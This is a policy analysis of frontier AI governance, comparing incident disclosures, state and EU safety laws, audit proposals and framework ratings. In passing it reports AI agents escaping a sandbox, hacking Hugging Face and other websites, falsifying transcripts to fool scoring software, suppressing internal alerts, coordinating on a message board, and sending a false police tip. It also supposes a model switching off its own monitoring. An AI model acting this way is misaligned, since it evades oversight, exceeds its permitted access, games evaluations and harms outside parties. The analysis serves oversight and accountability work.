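On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents in which Claude had hacked real websites during tests. Not For Private Gain distinguishes Anthropic's failure, which was mistakenly leaving its models outside a sandbox, from that of OpenAI, whose agents broke out of one. It calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact.

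Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A mistaken setting is easier to correct than a barrier that models can defeat, so the different responses were reasonable at the time. But in October, Anthropic's models tried to access government websites, and one sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, Engadget reported.

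Anthropic planned an independent review of the three incidents, but no result appears to be public. OpenAI did better here, because METR and Redwood published their findings 36 days after it disclosed the attack. Anthropic's advantage was that its next risk report was due soon anyway. That report, in August, covered the incidents as part of an assessment of the whole company. OpenAI publishes no equivalent report on a fixed schedule, so each of its disclosures has covered only the immediate problem.

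### Review after a failure and review on a schedule

OpenAI's experience shows why companies need both scheduled reviews and reviews set off by a failure. Its scheduled review, due in April, produced no new text, and the company faced no consequences. The July attack led to two long public reports within seven weeks, and to subpoenas from California, Delaware and the FTC. A routine annual review also seems very unlikely to persuade OpenAI to pause its most valuable training.

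But a review after a failure begins only when someone recognises the failure. OpenAI could have done so in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, when it treated a takeover by its own agents as a security fault to repair. It might have discovered the Hugging Face attack even if Hugging Face had said nothing, because separate activity inside its own network triggered the alert on July 19. It is less certain that OpenAI would have told the public, because it kept many other incidents to itself.

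Such reviews also tend to concentrate on whatever has just gone wrong. Investigators have learned a great deal about one week of cybersecurity testing, but that does not help anyone judge OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons. A scheduled review can cover risks that have not yet caused an accident. A review in April could have made OpenAI decide, months before it had a Critical model, what safeguards such a model would need. The reviewers probably wouldn't have predicted the message board, since the first message came in May.

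A third option is to require a review after a near miss. OpenAI is developing rules of this kind, which will list the agent behaviour that staff must escalate, such as trying to get around a boundary or coordinating with agents in other tests. The rules will also specify who can pause the work and who can approve a restart. They would have given the responders on June 27 a reason to take the matter to someone more senior, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. As OpenAI describes the plan, however, the alerts go to its own safety, security and research staff, and it has not promised that anyone will tell the SSC.

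## Laws that require developers to re-check themselves

OpenAI can rewrite its planned rules on near misses whenever it likes, just as Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. Laws in California, New York and the European Union limit that freedom by requiring the largest developers to keep a safety framework, review it at least once a year and report some failures to officials. The developers still write the frameworks and do most of the reviewing themselves.

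California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity". Legislators then amended it to align with California's law, and she signed the new version in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws now share most of their wording, based on a comparison of AGORA's copy of the California statute, *California SB 53* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

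In the EU, the AI Act sets the binding duties. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can show they meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the Code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
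|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. | The same, for models that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones |
| Review of the framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it |
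| After a change to the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | The same | Give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. Publish a summary if assessing or reducing the risks requires it. |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
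| Reports on internal use | A confidential summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | No separate report. The report on a model for sale also covers the company's own use of it. |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the risk of serious incidents, and an anonymous channel inside large developers | Nothing in this act | General EU whistleblower law. The Code treats not retaliating as a sign of a healthy risk culture. |
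| Outside assessment | Not compulsory, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | The same | Compulsory for model evaluations, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 |

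### What the yearly review has to contain

California and New York both require a large developer to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework every year. Neither law specifies what the company must examine, and the company has to publish something only if it makes a material change. A company could therefore reread its framework, change nothing and tell nobody. OpenAI may have done this with its Preparedness Framework in April 2026, and these laws would not have made it easier to find out whether it did.

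The state laws do more for compliance because a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. In California, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and internal use. In New York, it must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, which gives a court a slightly firmer basis for judging compliance. Neither state sets a level of risk that a developer may not exceed, so an official who thinks a framework is too weak has little to enforce.

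The EU Code requires both an adequacy review and a compliance review. In the adequacy review, the company considers whether its framework suits how it develops and uses models now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. In the compliance review, it lists every departure from the framework since the last assessment, explains why each happened, and plans a remedy for any that could happen again.

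The Code also requires a company to reassess its framework before the next annual assessment if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Samwald and colleagues give serious incidents and near misses as examples of such grounds, including incidents involving "similar models". The break-in at Hugging Face could therefore be a reason for other companies that follow the Code to reassess their frameworks, even though only OpenAI's agents took part.

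Companies that follow the Code must also write a report on each model before they sell it in the EU. In the report, they must justify accepting the model's risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. This is a good rule because a reviewer can later check whether those conditions have occurred. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a stronger one is less than a month away.

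European officials get these documents almost unredacted, while the public may get only a summary. In California, the public can read the whole framework except for redactions, which the company must explain, but the summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. So the public probably learns more about a company's promises under California's system than under Europe's, though European regulators learn more about its conduct than California's do.

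New York's main addition is a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, which large developers pay for. The office can write further rules, such as requiring more information after an incident. A large developer must also file a statement identifying its main owners and contacts before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is negligible for a large developer.

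California's law is more useful to a governance reviewer than New York's because it includes whistleblower rules. A large developer must update someone who reports a concern anonymously on its investigation every month, and inform its directors at least every quarter. But the special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The OpenAI responders who saw the agents' message board on June 27 would probably qualify, but a salesperson who overheard them discussing it would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

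### Models below the computing threshold

Both states define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, counting the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Kaplan counted the same way, they were not frontier models under either law, even though some were among the most capable in the world.

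Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But the law requires its framework and launch reports to cover only models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The danger is that a less careful developer could use efficient training to keep all its models below the threshold.

California's legislators anticipated that the definitions would become outdated, so they required the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update them. Only the legislature can make the changes. The EU definition should stay current longer because it depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

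### The Hugging Face attack under each law

How strict the incident deadlines are depends on what counts as an incident. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. If the break-in was a "critical safety incident" under California law, OpenAI had until August 4 to report it. New York's law would have required a report by July 23 if it had been in force.

It is unclear whether the break-in qualifies. In both states, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported anything like that from the attack.

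Under the remaining category, deception, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, provided that the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception. But the agents seem to have done this only to fool the scoring software, so OpenAI could argue that the falsification showed little about catastrophic risk. Later reports describe agents suppressing alerts inside the company, which seems closer to what the legislators had in mind.

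The same problem affects the more than 80 cases in which, according to California's complaint, OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. SB 53 required OpenAI to report them only if somebody was hurt or the agents deceived the company in a sufficiently alarming way. New York's shorter deadline won't help, because the state defines an incident in the same way.

The EU Code fits the attack better. A company that follows it must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, which was July 25 in this case. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the breach. It is less certain whether these duties apply to a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Code covers development before a launch and counts versions without safeguards as part of a model, but a model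 that never goes on sale may not count as a version of any model on the EU market.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The first public complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. According to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), the group argued that OpenAI's framework required a report for models with that rating on safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not produced one.

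Part of the dispute is about what OpenAI's framework meant. Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's argument that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". His point that the law let OpenAI choose its own rule is fair, but it doesn't settle what the rule required.

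Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for these penalties. His office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", so a lack of staff may explain some of the delay. His lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws about unfair competition and public nuisance.

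No official summary of incidents exists yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must start producing summaries from January 1, 2027, and New York's new office from January 1, 2028. These summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which company had them. California's attorney general must also begin yearly summaries of whistleblower reports in 2027.

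In May 2026 the European Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings about it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their availability and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office does this work.

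The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

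In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed the requests about safety. They concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

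According to Mondaq, each request must warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient. METR had no such power when it questioned Anthropic. As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have fined a frontier developer or announced its own evaluation, so it is unclear how strictly it will enforce the rules.

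### OpenAI's second framework

A law that makes a company's promises binding gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI has not withdrawn its Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated the new document as its framework under SB 53. The new document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code. Not For Private Gain complains that it is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, and is right on three important subjects.

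| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party testing | OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable testers are available. | OpenAI "may" seek input from outsiders, including independent evaluators. |
| Internal deployment | It covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. | It covers internal use "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. |
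| Stopping development | OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. | OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It has no explicit duty to stop developing one. |

The difference on third-party testing is the smallest, since OpenAI decides when to invite testers under either document. But a clause that says OpenAI "may" do something can't be broken, and the same is true of the similar clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The EU Code still requires OpenAI to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as an existing one or a proper search finds nobody suitable. The weak wording matters more in California, which has no such rule.

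OpenAI's wording on internal deployment may be narrower than California's SB 53. The law requires a framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI mentions only that risk, and only in some cases, which leaves out other internal dangers such as a model helping an employee build a biological weapon.

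The difference on stopping development mattered in practice by August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. The voluntary document contained the rule about halting development, but the one OpenAI had designated under California law did not. The newer framework allows staff to approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if its remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that they should not approve a model whose risk is unacceptable, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to pausing development.

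OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company keeps two documents because the newer one meets the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, while the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect practices that go beyond the law. The older document can also use its own definitions of catastrophe and doesn't depend on legal computing thresholds. The last reason is a good one, because many capable models may fall below 10²⁶ operations.

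It is also reasonable to argue that a company needs somewhere to try out ambitious ideas, because lawyers would remove anything uncertain if every experimental rule became enforceable on publication. The newer document, though weaker in some ways, does have risk tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. It also lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but OpenAI is still developing a way to assess it and has set no tiers for it. OpenAI promises to assess the document every 12 months and publish a log of material changes, which it must present to the Safety and Security Committee.

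This makes the stronger promises harder to enforce. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February because people took the Preparedness Framework to be the company's legal framework. OpenAI would now answer a similar complaint by pointing to the other document. An attorney general could reply with two arguments. First, SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. Second, the law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. No court has tested either argument.

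### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

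The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. An auditor could therefore confirm many things that outsiders had to assume when they checked OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware. The developer must publish the audit report, with "appropriate redactions", within 30 days of receiving it.

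The audit is still a compliance review. The auditor judges whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. If OpenAI keeps promising only that it "may" consult outsiders, it will pass that part of the audit whether or not it consults anyone.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, while Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed the audits as "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The group has a point about standards, because auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. But auditors are unlikely to develop them without a law that requires developers to hire auditors, and the 2028 start gives auditors some time to do so.

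### Audits, resident evaluators and pre-emption in a federal law

A federal law could extend audits to the whole country or stop the states from requiring them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls "reverse federalism". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, at the same time. Congress does not appear to have passed either plan by early December.

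The best argument for national audits is that every large developer would face the same check, wherever it operated. In *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI also calls for strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A federal body like this could help write the standards that Illinois lacks. The risk is that Congress would copy the easiest part of the Illinois law. Auditors across the country could then certify compliance with weak frameworks, and the public could take this as proof of safety.

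Amodei proposed in September that evaluators work inside companies permanently, but none of these laws requires this. An evaluator in that position at OpenAI might have heard about the message board in June and asked why the tests were continuing. An annual auditor would have found out months later. But resident evaluators would see extremely valuable secrets, and they could come to sympathise with the people they work beside every day. A federal law could reduce the risk of such sympathy by having someone other than the company appoint, pay and dismiss the evaluators.

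Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the most contentious idea. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Supporters can point to real duplication in what Levi and colleagues call an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, since a developer may soon have to report the same incident to three states under different deadlines.

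But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same three laws as substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard. If that is right, pre-emption would reduce developers' paperwork a little but remove few conflicting duties. It could also leave the public much less protected if Congress replaced New York's 72-hour deadline and the Illinois audits with something weaker.

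Illinois sensibly lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard requires independent audits and incident reports at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires. California and New York allow a similar substitution for incident reports alone. These clauses let a developer avoid duplicate work without escaping review, but they can't stop Congress from overriding all three laws with a weaker one.

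## Proposals for regular audits, and ratings made from public documents

Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028, but there is no settled way to audit frontier developers. Researchers have published three detailed designs. Homewood and colleagues (May 2025) explain how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) describes auditors who work for the company but answer to its board. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes outside audits of whole companies, with each audit graded by how much a reader can rely on it.

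To compare them, suppose that Larkfield, the imaginary developer that tested only its public releases, also promises to brief its board on severe risks every quarter. It holds all four briefings. But in June a model switches off its own monitoring during a test, staff log the incident, and nobody tells the directors.

### Third-party compliance reviews

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could review a developer's compliance, and each lacks something important. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run such reviews and keep secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models but have no experience of compliance reviews. Consultants rarely offer this service, and specialist AI auditors mostly check companies that use AI rather than build it. Security auditors know more about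 technical controls than about corporate boards.

Law firms are good at interviewing people, and legal privilege can keep their findings confidential. That confidentiality benefits the company more than the public, as with CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI's lawyers after the Hugging Face attack.

The obvious choice of auditor is a team, such as an accounting firm that subcontracts to an evaluator. Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages, which a company can mix.

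| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluator | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Public statements, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations, code and monitoring systems |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls |
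| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| After a bad finding | Nothing waits | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Under the minimalist package, accountants would read Larkfield's board minutes, find four briefings and pass the company. They would never see the incident log.

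Under the more ambitious package, someone first turns the promise into an objective, such as giving directors an accurate picture of severe risks. They then list controls, which are specific things a reviewer can check. For example, Larkfield might have to name an employee to collect reports of every serious incident for the next briefing. The reviewers test a random selection of controls and interview staff, so they could well discover that June's briefing left something out.

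But Larkfield, or a firm it hires, would write the controls before the review. If those controls cover only the date of each meeting and who attended, Larkfield will pass again. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to point out promises that are too vague to test, so the directors would at least learn that "brief" could mean almost anything. Without agreed standards, two competent reviewers could examine the same company and disagree because they started from different lists of controls.

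Other industries differ in how much they publish. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its power plant reviews confidential, which encourages staff to speak openly, though a plant may announce that a review took place. In finance, the reviewer often writes the public summary, which makes it harder for a company to leave out bad news. The financial model seems better for frontier AI. Nuclear plants also answer to regulators who can shut them down, so a confidential review doesn't have to reassure the public by itself.

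Security is a more serious reason for caution, because a reviewer with wide access could leak model weights or reveal how a company protects them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about 12 a year, and the count includes third parties other than auditors, so it doesn't show that reviews are especially dangerous. Banks and cloud companies already let outsiders inspect their security. They record which files reviewers open, limit what each person can see, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room.

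### Internal auditors who answer to the board

Internal auditing dates back to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. Its main protection is that auditors report directly to the board, so the executives whose work they examine don't control what the directors hear. In the design by Gomez and colleagues, a chief audit executive identifies where the company's risks are greatest and proposes an audit plan for the coming months, which the board approves.

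The auditors could examine three layers of the company:

- **Models:** whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how a model really behaves, and whether its safeguards work.
- **Systems:** whether the company can protect model weights, control access, notice misuse and respond to incidents.
- **Governance:** whether the board, safety committees and release rules work, and whether warnings reach people who can act on them.

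Audits of models provide the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance cost less, and their conclusions last longer because companies reorganise less often than they update models. Developers already hire outsiders to test models, so internal auditors would probably add most in the other two layers. At OpenAI, for instance, internal auditors could have tested whether a warning like the one on June 27 would reach someone who could stop the cybersecurity tests.

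Internal auditors at Larkfield could find the omission by comparing the board papers with the incident log. Their job is to judge whether the briefings work, which goes beyond confirming that the meetings took place. But they would report to the same directors who failed to ask about incidents. If the directors ignored the finding, nobody outside Larkfield would know.

This also means that internal auditors can be only as independent as the board. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both sit on the boards of the companies they run. Gomez and colleagues cite Jonas Schuett, who warned that genuine independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders. Having the auditors report to a committee with no executives on it would be a sensible precaution.

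Auditors who are employees can see a company's secrets without taking them outside the company. Outside auditors are more independent and may know more, but the company must trust them with its secrets. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists, because the head can decide who sees which material.

They also cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days. An auditor who came once a year would find about three newer models each time. Yearly audits may be enough for the board's procedures, but monitoring systems and safeguards need more frequent checks.

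The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a reason to consider all this, because signatories must make someone responsible for providing assurance about how they manage severe risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code doesn't require an internal audit department, so a company could assign the job to someone much less independent.

### Frontier AI auditing and its assurance levels

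Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to compare a company's practices with the law and industry best practice, as well as with the company's own framework. The auditors would choose their own tests instead of repeating the company's. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the company as a whole, because good results for individual models can hide a bad process for deciding what to do with those models.

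An auditor might need access to model internals, training processes, computing budgets, governance records and staff. How much access depends on which of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) the audit is meant to reach.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | The findings about that system hold if the company's information was accurate |
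| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | The findings cover the company more broadly, but it could still have deceived the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less on trust and covers the full range of relevant systems and processes | The findings depend on fewer assumptions, but deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, using methods that can withstand deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

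Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best existing practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

An AAL-1 auditor might discover that Larkfield's model can switch off its monitoring, but might not check what the board knew. An AAL-2 auditor would read the board papers and interview staff, and would probably find the omission unless Larkfield had deleted the log entry and told employees to keep quiet. AAL-4 is meant for companies that would hide evidence in this way.

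The levels are useful because "independently audited" means very little without them. They could also mislead, since a company can advertise its audit prominently and mention the level in a footnote. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions to lapse when those conditions change. That would solve much of the problem of outdated checks, provided someone is watching for the changes.

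Payment is harder to fix, because under all three designs the developer would normally pay the auditors, directly or through salaries. A small auditor might depend on one developer for most of its income, and an evaluator that also sells model tests to the developer has another reason to please it. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that fraud and collusion are less likely with a Big Four auditor, but those firms know the least about frontier AI.

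Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise audit contracts so that companies cannot shop for lenient terms, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is a common fund. New York's new AI office will charge large developers for its costs, and a similar fee could pay for auditors whom the developers don't choose.

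Few people have the expertise to carry out these audits, and many of them already have ties to the field. Several of the paper's authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which could expect more business if companies adopted the proposal. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors would need credible oversight. They suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to show the auditors directly. This might also save experts time, but the auditors would need a reason to trust the AI, especially if the company being audited had built it.

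### What companies have tried

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have published the results of a full compliance review, internal audit or AAL-rated audit. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, have both promised compliance reviews about once a year, but neither seems to have released any findings.

Internal audit is rarer still. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that seven of 12 companies' frameworks did not mention it, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft came closest, by placing its framework under its existing internal audit. It is unclear whether the auditors judge how well AI risks are controlled or only whether staff follow the procedure. Companies seldom publish internal audits, so others may have done some in private.

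METR's reviews are the closest thing to frontier AI auditing. In its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR had roughly the access that AAL-2 requires and disputed the company's public account of how fast its research was accelerating. But the study addressed one question about one company, and a full AAL-2 audit would also cover security, misuse and how the company makes decisions.

### Scoring safety frameworks from their text

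Because audits are rare, outsiders mostly judge companies by what they publish. Stelling and colleagues, who worked for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. The possible scores on each criterion were 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, where 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard.

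The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it decides which risks are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who makes and checks the decisions. Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. They marked a company down for writing that it "may" do something.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Reducing risks | Deciding what is acceptable | Identifying risks |
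|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
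| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

Anthropic's governance score shows how the method works. It has six parts, and each part is itself an average of a few criteria.

| Part | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 44% | 11.0 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 39% | 7.8 |
| Audit | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
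| Board and other oversight | 20% | 50% | 10.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 63% | 6.3 |
| Transparency | 5% | 72% | 3.6 |

The points add up to 48.7, which rounds to 49%. Averaging that with Anthropic's other three group scores (26%, 21% and 41%) gives 34%.

Anthropic's 50% for audit is the average of 25% for internal audit and 75% for external audit. It earned the 75% by promising a compliance review about once a year, and the score does not depend on whether it publishes a review. The promise adds 7.5 points to Anthropic's governance score and nearly two points to its overall score, where it leads OpenAI by about half that much.

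This is the main objection to rating documents. A company can raise its score by hiring a good writer. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether a commitment exists, not whether the company keeps it or designed it well. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the documentation that should have contained its promised test results. Larkfield would do well on the criterion about reporting risks to the board, because its promise is clear, and the raters would have no way to learn about June. (That criterion counts for less than 1% of the total in any case.)

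G42's high position is open to doubt for a different reason, which is that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the researchers disclose. G42 then received the best score for external audits. Financial auditors normally avoid judging their own work. The researchers also suggest that companies outside the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

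The ratings are still useful for comparing a company's promises over time. For example, Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils that took part in decisions, but its newer version refers only to an "appropriate governance function", and the company's score fell. Giving lower scores to promises that use the word "may" also gives companies a reason to write firm ones, which partly offsets the pressure from laws such as California's SB 53 to promise less.

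The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best clause on each criterion from any of the 12 frameworks, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where that company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Other industries already have risk officers, audit departments and board committees, so most companies could improve here without inventing anything. Deciding how much risk from AI is acceptable is harder, and combining the best clauses on it would score only 39%.

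These scores are already out of date for Anthropic, because the researchers assessed the policy that it replaced in February 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. The newest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including tests of models, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. Seven experts read the evidence, which the institute collected up to June 3, and graded each company in each area. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

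| Company | Index, overall | Index, governance and accountability | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 34% | 49% |
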